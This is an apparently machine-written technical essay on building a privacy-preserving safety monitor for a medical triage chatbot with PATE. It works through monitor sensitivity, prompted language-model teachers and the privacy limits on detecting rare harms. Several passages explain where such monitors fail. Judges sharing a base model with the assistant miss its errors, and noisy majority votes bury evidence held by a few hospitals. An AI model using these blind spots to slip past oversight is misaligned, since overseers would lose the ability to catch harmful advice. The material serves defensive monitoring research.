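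Sensitivity and specificity matter more to an overseer. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe conversations that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of safe conversations that it does not flag. The table shows three imaginary monitors checking 10,000 conversations, of which 100 contain unsafe advice.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | Missed harms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
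| Never flags anything | 0% | 100% | 99.0% | 100 | 0 |
| Cautious about flagging | 50% | 99% | 98.5% | 50 | 99 |
| Quick to flag | 90% | 90% | 90.0% | 10 | 990 |

The most accurate monitor is useless. If a missed harm is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, as in the earlier example of the clinicians' reviews, the monitor that flags readily does the least harm, although it is the least accurate.

The same thing happens with real data. In Patro and colleagues' study, the best model for catching early returns found 67% of them, with a specificity of 52%. Its accuracy works out at about 53%, below the 89% that a model would get by predicting no early returns. *Predicting Elevated Risk of Hospitalization Following Emergency Department Discharges* (2024) analysed 9.9 million emergency visits, of which 1.3% led to a hospital stay within a week, and rejected accuracy as a measure for this reason.

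Some of the high accuracies that researchers report for the diabetes data have other causes. *EmbPred30* (2020) lists results from 78.5% to 94%, and the highest appears to come from a study that added artificial patients to the rarer group. Emi-Johnson and Nkrumah decided against this technique because it can distort the data and cause overfitting. Patro and colleagues warn that results can also be inflated when one patient's stays appear in both the training and the test data, because a model can do well by recognising the patient.

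The overseer of a monitor trained with PATE needs the sensitivity and specificity of both the student and a non-private model, measured on conversations that resemble real use. Comparing only their accuracy could be misleading. Both may miss nearly every harm, just as both diabetes models may have missed nearly every positive case, and it would then look as if privacy hadn't made the monitor any worse.

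### Other clinical tests of PATE

Few other clinical tests exist, and their privacy guarantees are weak or missing. Fay and colleagues adapted PATE to outlining brain tumours, using scans from 335 patients. They trained each of eight teachers on 31 scans, then used the teachers to label 62 more for a student. They measured the overlap between the predicted and true outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match.

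| Model | Dice coefficient |
|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data, without privacy | 0.869 |
| Eight teachers combined, without noise | 0.811 |
| Eight teachers combined, with noise | 0.799 |
| Student | 0.785 |
| Noisy averaging of model updates, at the same ε | 0.756 |

Most of the loss came before the researchers added any noise. Splitting the scans among eight teachers accounts for up to 0.058 of the total drop of 0.084, although the model without privacy also had more scans to learn from. The noise accounts for another 0.012, and training the student for the remaining 0.014.

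However, the noise was far too weak to guarantee privacy. The total ε was 125.94, and the δ of 10⁻² would by itself allow a procedure to publish one scan in a hundred. Fay and colleagues calculate that, with the same noise, at least 37 institutions would be needed to bring ε below 10. By their formula, 250 hospitals would bring ε down to about 2.1, even with δ = 10⁻⁵. That assumes each hospital has enough scans to train a teacher as good as those in the study.

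The newest study, Vlasiu and Frincu's *Private Ensembles, Public Confidence* (2026), shows what can happen when there are few records. They built an autism screening tool using 900 answers to a ten-question form. They found that adding noise to the teachers' votes made the results too inaccurate, so they replaced the noise with a method based on RSA encryption. Encryption can hide the votes while the parties count them, but it doesn't limit what the final label reveals, and the paper gives no value for ε.

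The screening stage was 100% accurate on held-out forms, and the full system was 97.2% accurate on artificially varied answers. Vlasiu and Frincu call the work a preliminary proof of concept. They point out that the dataset has no record of how children were labeled as autistic. If the labels came from the form itself, the model could get a perfect score by learning to add up the answers.

Of the three clinical tests, one had a reasonable ε but a doubtful task, one had a believable task but an ε of 126, and one had no stated ε. Kehl and colleagues' study is the most relevant to a monitor that reads text, but it used no noise. None of these studies shows how many dangerous cases a student would miss under a meaningful privacy guarantee.

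### Adding noise to the training instead

Most medical work on differential privacy uses DP-SGD, which trains a single model directly on the private records. At each step, training computes a gradient for every record in a small batch. The gradient is the direction of change in the model's weights that would increase its error on that record fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. DP-SGD limits the size of each gradient so that no record has too much influence, adds them up, and adds Gaussian noise before changing the weights:

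θ ← θ − (η/L) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + N(0, σ²C²I) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, gᵢ for the gradient from record i, L for the number of records in the batch, C for the largest size allowed for each record's gradient, and η for the step size. The privacy loss accumulates over the steps, much as it does over labels in PATE.

DP-SGD needs no public pool and doesn't split the data, so the model can learn from every private record. This would suit a chatbot provider that holds all its logs in one place and has no non-sensitive conversations to label. But DP-SGD works only for models trained with gradients, which excludes random forests. It is also slow. Bao and Bindschaedler report that each pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as in ordinary training.

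DP-SGD would require the 250 hospitals either to pool their records or to exchange updates many times during training. The standard version also protects only individual records. Protecting a whole hospital requires limiting that hospital's entire update and hiding it with noise. The noisy averaging that Fay and colleagues compared with PATE works this way, and PATE did better, though at an ε too high to guarantee much privacy. With one teacher per hospital, PATE already protects whole hospitals, and the hospitals don't have to train at the same time.

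### Which is more accurate?

In 2016, PATE had a clear lead on simple images. Papernot and colleagues reported 98.00% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 2.04, compared with an earlier DP-SGD result of 97% at ε = 8. DP-SGD has since improved. Bao and Bindschaedler used it to train models 500 times at each of several privacy levels, and the models' average accuracy on MNIST was 96.80% at ε = 1 and 98.27% at ε = 4. PATE's result is still good for its ε, but the comparison favours PATE because its student had 9,000 extra images from the same source, and because its ε depends on the votes and a version safe to publish would be higher.

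Pretraining on public data now affects accuracy more than the choice of method does. On CIFAR10, Bao and Bindschaedler's DP-SGD models trained from scratch averaged 42.45% accuracy at ε = 1, compared with 77.56% without privacy. Models pretrained on other images averaged 97.83% at ε = 1, compared with 98.32% without privacy. A variant of PATE that replaces teachers with nearest neighbours reached 70.80% at ε = 2.92, about the same as the best DP-SGD models trained from scratch at that privacy level. PATE can use pretraining too, since the hospitals and the overseer can start from any public model.

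The medical results for DP-SGD vary widely. These come from the studies that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed.

| Task | Measure | Without privacy | Stricter privacy | Looser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.897 | 0.840 (ε = 0.5) | 0.874 (ε = 7.9) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUROC | 0.997 | 0.920 (ε = 0.5) | 0.993 (ε = 8) |
| Speech disorders | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (ε = 0.9) | 95.3% (ε = 7.5) |
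| Skin images | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (ε = 3) | 61.2% (ε = 10) |

Private training loses little accuracy on large sets of standardised images, but much more on smaller and more varied datasets. Triage conversations are probably closer to the second group, but the review's list of DP-SGD studies includes none on free-text notes. Pretraining also mattered. In one of the X-ray studies, models trained from scratch learned nothing useful, while pretrained ones stayed close to the accuracy of non-private models.

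Direct comparisons of PATE and DP-SGD are rare. Mohammadi and colleagues cite one in which PATE often gave a better trade-off for generating data, if the private records could be split up effectively. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, the journal version of their review, recommends considering alternatives to DP-SGD when a strict privacy budget makes its training unstable or when the data can't be brought together. The hospitals may face both problems.

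### How far to trust the reported gains

Bao and Bindschaedler also tested 11 techniques for private training that their inventors had called the best available. They reproduced the published results of all 11, but only seven had all their claimed benefits on other datasets or models. The weaker papers had often tested few tasks or reported a single run. All 11 techniques were for DP-SGD, so the study neither supports nor undermines PATE's results, but PATE papers can have the same weaknesses.

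Random variation is part of the problem. The 500 DP-SGD runs on MNIST at ε = 8 differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, yet their accuracy ranged from 97.09% to 98.93%. Two runs of the same method can differ by more than the one percentage point that separated PATE from DP-SGD in 2016. Bao and Bindschaedler also simulated a dishonest researcher who runs one method ten times, keeps the best three results and compares them with three ordinary runs. At ε = 1, this produced a false improvement in 397 of 1,000 attempts when judged by a common rule of thumb, and in 186 when judged by a proper statistical test.

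Choosing a good seed can also break DP-SGD's privacy guarantee, because the seed determines the noise. Even honest tuning loses privacy if it involves repeated training on the private records. With PATE, training the student doesn't involve the records once the overseer has the labels. The overseer can therefore try 50 seeds and several kinds of model, and keep the student that catches the most harms on a public test set, without further privacy loss. Average accuracies don't reflect this advantage. The chosen student then needs a fresh test set, because the best of so many students will have scored well partly by luck.

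## Teacher votes from language models

A hospital that has recorded only a few dozen cases of unsafe advice can't train a good classifier of conversations from scratch. It may be able to use a large language model instead, which can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers. The hospital would write a prompt containing an instruction, ten of its own cases marked "safe" or "unsafe", and the conversation to judge. The model's answer is the hospital's vote. All 250 hospitals can use the same model, so their teachers differ only in the cases in their prompts.

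These prompts need as much protection as trained teachers do. In *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots*, Duan, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 with one private example at a time. They tried to distinguish each example from 50 others using the model's confidence in the correct label. The attack's average AUROC was 0.84.

### PromptPATE

To prevent this, Duan and colleagues built PromptPATE, the first version of PATE to use prompts as teachers. They made 200 teachers, each consisting of GPT-3 prompted with one private example. The teachers voted on up to 500 public texts under the Confident-GNMax rule. The student was also a prompt with a single example. To choose that example, the researchers tried the newly labelled texts, checked how well the model then predicted the teachers' other labels, and kept the best one.

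The table shows accuracy on four standard tasks, with δ = 10⁻⁶. In the last column, the public texts came from a different source than the private ones, and ε was almost the same.

| Task | No examples | 200 teachers, no noise | Best single private example | Student | Student's ε | Student, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | 76.3% | 90.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 0.178 | 87.2% |
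| News topics | 62.0% | 72.8% | 78.2% | 71.7% | 0.248 | 67.9% |
| Question types | 40.7% | 57.6% | 58.7% | 52.8% | 0.281 | 50.9% |
| Encyclopedia categories | 44.2% | 81.6% | 85.6% | 80.3% | 0.194 | 74.6% |

A larger version of GPT-3 reached 92.3% on film reviews at ε = 0.147, and 92.7% at ε = 0.154 with reviews from another source. (The paper's abstract pairs the higher accuracy with the lower ε.)

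These values of ε are far below the 2.04 that Papernot and colleagues needed for handwritten digits, because the teachers mostly agreed and a prompt needs few labels. In one test, accuracy stopped improving after about 100 queries. A publishable figure would be higher, as with the earlier exact values.

The results for public texts from another source are encouraging for an overseer, whose pool will never quite match real conversations. But the student is just GPT-3 prompted with one labelled public text, so very little information from the private data can have reached it. Much of its gain may come from seeing what kind of answer the task requires, which a text labelled by a person would show equally well. Duan and colleagues don't compare the student with GPT-3 prompted that way. The overseer wants labels that only the hospitals' records can support, and one example can't convey many of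 those. A current model could take hundreds of labelled conversations in its prompt, or the overseer could train a student on them in the ordinary way.

### Later versions

A method called DP-ICL has no student. The whole ensemble answers every query, so each answer uses privacy budget. *Open LLMs are Necessary for Current Private Adaptations* (Hanke, Blanchard and colleagues, 2024) compared DP-ICL, run with 100 prompts on GPT-4 Turbo, with a small open model fine-tuned using DP-SGD. Both were about 96% accurate on film reviews at ε = 8. Answering 10,000 queries cost $138 with the ensemble and $0.78 with the open model, which also cost $27.60 to train. The comparison assumes that one party holds all the private data, so it is more relevant to a chatbot provider than to the hospitals.

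Hanke and colleagues also point out a leak that ε doesn't cover. When a hospital sends a teacher prompt to a commercial model, the company that runs the model sees both the private examples and the query. If that company had also developed the triage assistant, the hospitals would be giving their records to the party under investigation. To avoid this, each hospital would have to run an open model on its own machines.

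Other work changes which examples the teachers use, or how the aggregator combines their answers. *Differentially Private In-Context Learning with Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) retrieves private examples that resemble the query instead of using a fixed set. *Private PoEtry* (2026) replaces the vote with a product of experts, which takes account of each teacher's confidence. *SnapAudit* (2025) sets out the rule, which for the hospitals would be

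label = argmax_k { (ε/2Γ) · Σᵢ max(ln pᵢ(k), −Γ) + G_k }.

Here pᵢ(k) is the probability of label k under hospital i's prompt, Γ limits how much one prompt can count against a label, and G_k is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution.

This could help in the earlier example where 50 hospitals with heart units recognise bad advice about chest pain and 200 others don't. Suppose the 50 assign a 99% probability to "unsafe" and the 200 assign only 60% to "safe". An ordinary vote almost always returns "safe". With Γ = 3 and ε = 0.1 per label, the product of experts returns "unsafe" 76% of the time. The method works only if the probabilities are meaningful, and a model that assigns high probability to a wrong answer would do more damage here than in a vote.

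### Voting on each word

An overseer might also want the teachers to write text, such as an explanation of why some advice was unsafe or realistic conversations for the public pool. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the teachers can vote on each token, choosing from the model's whole vocabulary instead of between "safe" and "unsafe".

GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the aggregator has to add noise to the vote count for each one. Suppose ten next words are equally good and the 250 hospitals divide evenly among them, giving each word 25 votes. With σ = 40, some token with no votes wins more than 99% of the time. Even a word with all 250 votes loses about 3% of the time. The aggregator can shorten the list to tokens that are likely under a public model, but the good words would still split the vote, even if no teacher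 made a mistake.

Every token also counts as an answer, so in the worst case a conversation of 500 tokens has the same privacy loss as 500 labels (ε = 4.1 with σ = 40).

*Public Data Assisted Differentially Private In-Context Learning* (2025) uses whole answers instead of voting on tokens. Some answers come from prompts with private examples and others from prompts with public examples. The method groups similar answers, adding noise to protect the private ones, and represents each group by the public-prompt answer closest to its centre. The private examples influence which answer is chosen but don't supply its words.

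### Coordinating the teachers' choices

Cohen and colleagues keep the token-by-token vote but change how each teacher picks its token. Normally, each model draws at random from its own probabilities, independently of the others. In Hot PATE, the teachers share the randomness:

1. A program draws a random number u_j for every token j from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and gives all the teachers the same numbers.
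2. Teacher i divides the probability it assigns to each token by that token's number, and votes for the token with the highest ratio, p_j⁽ⁱ⁾/u_j.
3. The aggregator counts the votes and adds noise as usual.

A very small u_j makes every teacher more likely to choose token j. Over many draws, each teacher still chooses each token as often as its own probabilities specify. But two teachers choose the same token with probability (1 − d)/(1 + d), where d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of tokens. Teachers with identical probabilities always agree, and teachers with d = 0.2 agree 67% of the time. Without coordination, two teachers choosing among ten equally likely tokens agree 10% of the time.

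If all the hospitals' models rate the ten good words equally, all 250 votes now go to the same word, and the next draw may pick a different one. The privacy proof doesn't change, because each teacher votes without seeing the other teachers' probabilities, and a change to one hospital's records still changes only one vote.

Cohen and colleagues prove two properties. First, if at least τ teachers give a token a probability of q or more, the token appears in the output with a probability at least proportional to q times the share of teachers that support it. This holds however small q is. Second, no token becomes much more likely than its average probability across the teachers. In one differentially private version, τ is 4·ln(1/δ)/ε. At ε = 1 per token and δ = 10⁻⁵, about 46 hospitals would have to support a token for the first property to apply. At ε = 0.1, the number would be 461, which exceeds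 the total number of hospitals.

This guarantee therefore does not ensure that a detail only one hospital knows, such as a patient's name, appears in the output, because the detail has too little support. If the prompt asked for a patient's ID number, every teacher would give a different answer and the aggregator would have to abstain.

One of the experiments closely resembles the hospitals' situation. It used 512 teachers, each consisting of the open model Llama 3.1 8B prompted with ten examples. The examples were instructions written for chatbots. The researchers treated these as private, and the teachers had to write new ones. With coordination, the leading token consistently got at least about 60% of the votes, but without it, the leading token often got less than 20% when many words would fit.

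The experiment used vote thresholds as a stand-in for privacy loss, so it does not provide an ε for a finished text. The leading token was ahead by at least 40% of the ensemble. With a lead that size, a formula in the paper requires about 7,600 teachers to guarantee ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ for a 500-token conversation. A large chatbot provider might have enough data for that, but the hospitals would need either a much weaker guarantee or an analysis that requires fewer teachers.

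The researchers also divided the examples among the teachers at random, which makes the teachers alike. Coordination helps when the teachers could all have written the same word, but it can't produce agreement when one hospital has seen a pattern that the others haven't.

### Text generation with PAC privacy

Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani use essentially the same coordination, since taking the logarithm of p/u gives their rule, ln p plus a Gumbel draw. But they replace differential privacy with PAC privacy, which limits an attacker's success under an assumed distribution of the data.

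They extend Zhu and colleagues' method from single predictions to text. As before, there are 128 models, each trained on about half of the data, and one of these overlapping training sets is the secret. The data are 2,048 Wikipedia articles, and each model is GPT-2 with a small fine-tuned add-on. For each token, the public GPT-2 lists its 200 most likely candidates, and each of the 128 models votes for one. If all the models agree, the system releases that token without noise. Otherwise, it takes the vote of the model trained on the secret set, adds noise fitted to the models' disagreement, and releases the candidate with the highest result.

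The limits on leakage for each token still add up to a limit for the whole text, even though each token becomes part of the input for the next. At the strictest setting, an attacker's maximum success rate after a million tokens is 51.08%, the same as after a million of Zhu and colleagues' image labels.

The researchers measured quality by how often the system predicted the next token of unseen articles.

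| Model | Always the top choice | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Public GPT-2 | 38.16% | 25.56% |
| PAC-private system, strictest setting | 42.44% | 30.57% |
| One model trained on all the articles, without privacy | 43.92% | 31.49% |

The private system kept 74% of the gain from the private articles in the first case and 84% in the second. Most of the loss came from training each model on half the articles, and little came from noise. All the models agreed on 83.4% of tokens, which needed no noise. On the others, noise at the strictest setting changed the result about half the time but hardly affected accuracy, because the majority's choice was seldom much better than the alternatives. Noise would probably harm a safety judge more, since a 150–100 vote among hospitals should be informative.

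PMixED is a differentially private system that mixes private models with a public one. It kept at most 56% of its own possible gain over 100 tokens and at most 3% over a million, while the PAC-private system kept 98% throughout. The researchers set the same limit for membership attacks on both systems, although PMixED's differential privacy is the stronger guarantee.

Copying is a more serious problem for patient records. When the researchers forced every model whose set contained a planted record to repeat it, the system printed the text about half the time, whether or not the secret set contained the record. An attacker could therefore read the text while learning almost nothing about the set. In Hot PATE, a phrase from one record starts with one vote because only one teacher has seen it, which makes the method better suited to conversations in which patients describe their symptoms in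 their own words.

### A safety judge made of 250 prompts

The overseer needs only labels to train a monitor. Suppose each hospital's prompt holds ten cases, each with the conversation, what happened to the patient, and a clinician's verdict. If 1% of all cases contain unsafe advice and the hospitals choose them at random, about 90% of the prompts will have no unsafe example. The hospitals should therefore pick five safe and five unsafe cases. This doesn't weaken the guarantee for a whole hospital, which holds however the hospital chooses its vote.

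The computing is affordable. If a case takes 1,500 tokens, the 250 prompts for each label use about four million tokens, which cost roughly $4 at the price Cohen and colleagues cite for a commercial model. The privacy accounting is the same as for trained teachers, so 1,000 labels with σ = 40 still have a worst-case ε of 6.0.

The main weakness is that each prompt contains only a few cases. Suppose the assistant plays down chest pain when the patient mentions it only after describing a bad back, and one in 100 unsafe cases follows this pattern. With five unsafe cases per prompt, only about 12 hospitals would have an example in their prompts. Even if one example is enough to change the model's answer, the vote is 238 to 12 for "safe", and noise almost never reverses it.

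Retrieval could fix this. If each hospital has 100 unsafe cases on file and selects the ten most relevant for every new conversation, about 158 hospitals would find an example of the pattern. The vote would then be 158 to 92 for "unsafe", and noise would reverse it 12% of the time. Each hospital still has only one vote, so searching all its records doesn't raise the worst-case ε per label. No one appears to have tested this on medical conversations.

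### What the base model brings

All 250 teachers also share whatever the base model learned from its original training data. That data probably includes the fact that crushing chest pain is an emergency, so every teacher would vote against the assistant telling a patient with that symptom to wait until morning. The privacy loss for that label is tiny, but the overseer could have got the same answer from the base model without any private cases.

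The overseer can therefore run the base model alone on the whole public pool, without any loss of privacy, and compare its answers with the teachers' labels. Where the two differ, the hospitals' records have probably added something, although noise causes some of the differences. The overseer could also treat the base model as the first student in Interactive-GNMax, which would then hold most of its votes where the records change the answer. With 250 teachers, however, noise would still make Interactive-GNMax's check unreliable.

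The ε covers only the cases in the prompts. If a patient once described their illness on a public forum and the base model memorised the post, all the teachers might repeat it, and their agreement would make the release appear to cause almost no privacy loss. The original training data can also affect how well private texts are protected. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested models fine-tuned with DP-SGD, not prompts or votes. At ε = 8, their strongest attack had an average AUROC of 0.78 when the private texts resembled the original training data and 0.73 when they didn't. Whether votes show the same difference is unknown.

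Marek and colleagues recommend an ε below 0.1, which most of the PATE results described so far would not meet. But their scores probably overstate the leakage. A guarantee of ε = 0.1 alone should limit such an attack to an AUROC of about 0.55, yet the averages at that level were 0.61 and 0.64, so something besides leakage from the fine-tuned model probably raised them.

The base model's mistakes are a bigger problem for oversight than its memory. A vote cancels out only the mistakes that teachers make independently, and teachers that share a base model repeat its mistakes. If the base model wrongly treats a symptom as harmless, and few hospitals have a case that shows otherwise, the teachers will vote almost unanimously for the wrong answer, with little privacy loss.

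The published results fit this concern. Duan and colleagues suggest that their teachers' agreement may come from the shared model. On all four tasks, the vote of 200 teachers was less accurate than the best single prompt. If the prompts had made independent mistakes, their vote would probably have beaten any one of them. On question types, the vote was wrong 42% of the time, but the student's ε was only 0.281. In Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani's system, the models were unanimous on 83% of tokens but predicted only about 43% correctly, so at least about half of their unanimous choices didn't match the real text. Many of those choices may still have been acceptable words, but a wrong safety label is less likely to be acceptable.

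The worst case is a judge built on the same base model as the triage assistant. The assistant's mistakes would then be the ones the judge is least likely to detect, and adding hospitals wouldn't help unless their cases corrected the error. PATE allows teachers of different kinds, so the hospitals could split up among five base models from different developers. Mistakes that only one or two of the models make would then be outvoted. The hospitals would also disagree more often, which would raise the privacy loss, but some of the lost agreement would have been agreement on shared mistakes. Models trained on much the same public text may still share many errors.

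## Rare harms and minority groups

Differential privacy keeps an attacker from telling whether one record is in the data. It equally keeps an honest overseer from telling whether the hospitals' records include one death caused by the triage assistant. A similar problem affects the detection of harms that only a few hospitals have seen, and sometimes of harms to patients from small groups.

### A limit that no test can beat

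Suppose the overseer applies some test to a private output to decide whether a particular incident is in the records. Let α be the test's false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it reports the incident when the records don't contain it. If S is the set of outputs that make the test report an incident, the definition of differential privacy gives

Pr[detection] = Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · α + δ,

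where D contains the incident and D′ doesn't. At ε = 1 and α = 1%, the overseer would detect the incident at most about 2.7% of the time. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove that limits of this kind on false alarms and missed detections are equivalent to the definition itself. A cleverer test therefore can't get round them.

When there are several incidents, getting from D to D′ takes several steps, and each step adds another ε to the exponent. The table shows the highest possible detection rate for a test with a 1% false alarm rate, if δ is negligible.

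| Incidents in the records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 10 | 2.7% | over 99.9% |
| 40 | 55% | over 99.9% |

If each hospital trains one teacher, the privacy guarantee ε covers all of a hospital's data, so it hides five hundred deaths at one hospital as well as it hides one death. The left-hand column then counts hospitals instead of incidents.

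The limit becomes negligible as ε grows. *Augmented Shuffle Differential Privacy Protocols for Large-Domain Categorical and Key-Value Data* (2025) illustrates this with a test whose false alarms and misses are equally common. Such a test must be wrong at least 27% of the time at ε = 1, but the minimum is almost zero once ε reaches 5. The privacy guarantee then no longer rules out a good test, but one may not exist, and in PATE the vote itself can still hide the incident.

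### Ten hospitals against 240

Suppose an update causes the assistant to tell patients on a new drug that a racing heart is harmless. Ten hospitals have treated patients who followed this advice and collapsed. The other 240 have had no such case, and their teachers do not flag the advice.

The vote is 240 to 10. With σ = 40, the overseer receives the label "safe" 99.998% of the time. The aggregator can't distinguish this vote from a well-founded consensus. The data-dependent analysis assigns it less than 1% of the worst-case privacy loss, and a consensus threshold doesn't stop it. If the overseer submitted 1,000 conversations with this failure, the chance of getting at least one "unsafe" label would be 2.4%, compared with 0.5% if no hospital had ever seen a case. Yet the worst-case ε for 1,000 labels is 6.0, and the formal limit at that value permits almost certain detection.

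A majority vote discards the minority's evidence. Without noise, the label would be "safe" every time, so a larger privacy budget, which only reduces the noise, wouldn't help.

Spreading the cases more evenly can leave each teacher with too few to learn from. Suppose there are 500 cases in all, which might be plenty for a single model trained on all of them. If ten hospitals have 50 each, their teachers can probably learn the pattern, but they lose the vote. If all 250 hospitals have two each, the result depends on how many teachers can learn from two cases. If 60% can, the vote is 150 to 100 for "unsafe" and the label is right 81% of the time. If only 30% can, the label is right 4% of the time.

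An experiment by Uniyal, Naidu and colleagues (2021), in *DP-SGD vs PATE*, uses almost exactly these numbers. They kept 500 training images of the digit 8 and 5,000 of every other digit from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. An ensemble of ten teachers, with about 50 eights each, gave the best results. With 250 teachers, each had about two eights, and accuracy on eights fell to nearly zero. Accuracy on eights also fell to nearly zero on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with 100 teachers and about 25 eights each. The researchers think the teachers had too few images to train properly, so the shortage of eights may not be the only cause.

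Suppose the hospitals are equally large and cases of a failure occur at random among them. If a teacher can learn to recognise the failure from one case, as a prompted language model perhaps can, half the hospitals will have enough cases after about 170 nationwide. If it needs five cases, the figure is about 1,170, and if it needs ten, about 2,420. Many patients will have been harmed by then. A noisy count would reveal a few hundred cases much sooner, but somebody must first know which failure to count.

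### Who loses when noise changes the labels

When the teachers are more evenly divided, noise does matter, and it can harm some groups more than others. Tran and Fioretto studied this on five datasets. Four are tables of personal data used to predict income, loan default, purchase of a bank deposit and severity of Parkinson's disease, with groups defined by race, gender or age. The fifth contains photographs of faces in nine age groups.

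They used ensembles of 20 to 200 teachers, typically with σ = 50, and labelled 200 public examples for the student. By the worst-case formula, that gives ε of about 2.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵. They measured how much the noise raised the student's error for each group, and defined unfairness as the largest difference in that increase between any two groups. If noise reduced accuracy from 90% to 70% for one group and from 80% to 70% for another, the unfairness would be 10 percentage points, even though the student would be equally accurate for both groups.

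Their analysis starts from how far the noise moves the student's parameters. For logistic regression, the average distance is at most

(1/(mλ)) · Σ p(x) · ‖x‖,

where m is the number of labelled examples, λ is the strength of a penalty on large parameters, p(x) is the probability that noise flips the label of x, and ‖x‖ is the size of the input. The researchers rescaled every feature to have mean zero, so a large ‖x‖ belongs to a person who is far from average. Flipped labels can therefore do the most damage when they fall on unusual people.

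The flip probability depends on how close an example is to the decision boundary, where the model gives its top labels equal probability. Tran and Fioretto measure closeness by 1 − Σ f_c(x)², where f_c(x) is the model's probability for label c. With two labels, this is 0 when one label has probability 1, and 0.5 when both are equally likely. In their experiments, examples near the boundary flipped more often, and the student's error rose with both the flip probability and the size of the input.

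Accuracy can therefore fall for a group that isn't small. If the assistant's conversations with patients who speak little English are harder to judge, the hospitals will disagree about them more often, and the noise will flip more of the labels on those conversations. *Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (Fioretto, Tran and colleagues, 2022) also warns against attributing such gaps to unbalanced data alone.

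Larger ensembles narrowed the gap between groups. This is expected, because at σ = 50, noise reverses even a unanimous vote 39% of the time with 20 teachers, compared with 0.2% of the time with 200.

These results leave out the harm in the 240-to-10 example because Tran and Fioretto compare the student with one trained on the same teachers' votes without noise. Both students would learn that the advice about a racing heart is safe, so the measured harm would be zero. An auditor who wants to know whether PATE disadvantages a group should compare the student with a model trained on all the records, or with the true outcomes.

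### Soft labels and what they cost

Tran and Fioretto's remedy is to release the noisy share of votes for each label instead of only the winner:

soft label for j = (n_j(x) + N(0, σ²)) / M,

where M is the number of teachers. The student then trains on both labels, weighted by these shares. When the vote is 126 to 124, noise changes the weights somewhat instead of reversing the label completely. Soft labels reduced the gap between groups on the credit-card and face datasets, and accuracy was similar or better. The method doesn't need to know which group anyone belongs to, which helps when the law restricts the collection of such data.

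Tran and Fioretto state that soft labels have the same privacy loss as ordinary ones. That is true in the worst case, because the usual bound for GNMax already covers the noisy counts and picking the winner is post-processing. But when the teachers agree, publishing only the winner has a lower privacy loss, and an aggregator that publishes the counts gives up that reduction. In a 250-to-0 vote, one hospital would almost never change the winner, but it could still change the counts by one, just as in a tie. The table compares publishing the counts with publishing only the winner for 1,000 conversations, with σ = 40 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

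| Votes | ε, winning labels only | ε, noisy counts |
|---|---|---|
| All 230 to 20 | 0.7 | 6.0 |
| 900 at 230 to 20, 100 at 150 to 100 | 1.8 | 6.0 |

The overseer might still want the counts for rare harms, because they can reveal a consistent minority. Suppose the overseer submits 32 conversations with the racing-heart failure. The winning label would almost certainly be "safe" every time. The overseer can estimate the number of "unsafe" votes from the two noisy counts, with a standard deviation of 28.3 per conversation, or 5.0 when averaged over all 32. A count of ten dissenting hospitals would then be two standard deviations above zero, at a worst-case ε of about 1.0. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it works only if hospitals rarely vote "unsafe" by mistake and the overseer already suspects the failure enough to collect 32 examples of it.

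### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) show in *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* that a differentially private model sometimes can't be fair in the sense of having exactly equal error rates for two groups, even if the method has access to the full distribution of the data. A monitor with equal error rates would catch the same share of unsafe advice in both groups and raise false alarms at the same rate.

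In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Agarwal found a gap in an earlier proof. The example that was supposed to be unfair satisfies the proof's own definition of fairness. Agarwal then proved a stronger result that also covers approximate fairness.

1. With δ = 0, a method that can produce a certain monitor from one dataset must have some chance of producing it from any neighbouring dataset, since e^ε times zero is still zero. Repeating this step reaches every possible dataset.
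2. If the method guarantees a fair monitor, every monitor that it can produce must therefore be fair whatever the data are.
3. Take a monitor that gives different answers to two conversations from different groups. There is always some possible set of facts that makes it wrong about both, and unfair to one group. Only a monitor that gives every conversation the same answer avoids this.

The theorem holds for any finite ε, but only if δ = 0, the fairness guarantee never fails, and the method must work on every possible dataset. The first step also applies to PATE with Gaussian noise, because noise gives every label some chance of winning. The hospitals therefore can't guarantee that the monitor will be fair. The theorem doesn't establish how likely an unfair monitor is, and the probability could be tiny.

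Cummings and colleagues themselves describe an efficient private method that is approximately fair with high probability. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning* (2018), Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues designed two algorithms that combine differential privacy with equal error rates across groups. The conflict between fairness and accuracy is milder if the model is allowed to use a person's group to make predictions. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that, for some distributions, an exact fairness requirement rules out every useful classifier even without a privacy requirement.

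*How unfair is private learning?* (Sanyal, Hu and Yang, 2022) proves a theorem that is more relevant to rare harms. The theorem allows δ to be above zero. It assumes that the population is long-tailed, with a few large subgroups and a great many tiny ones, and that the method makes no mistakes on subgroups that appear more than once in the data. It shows that in some cases a method with ε below 1.11 is wrong about fewer than 2.5% of people overall, but its error rate for the tiny subgroups is at least 50 percentage points higher.

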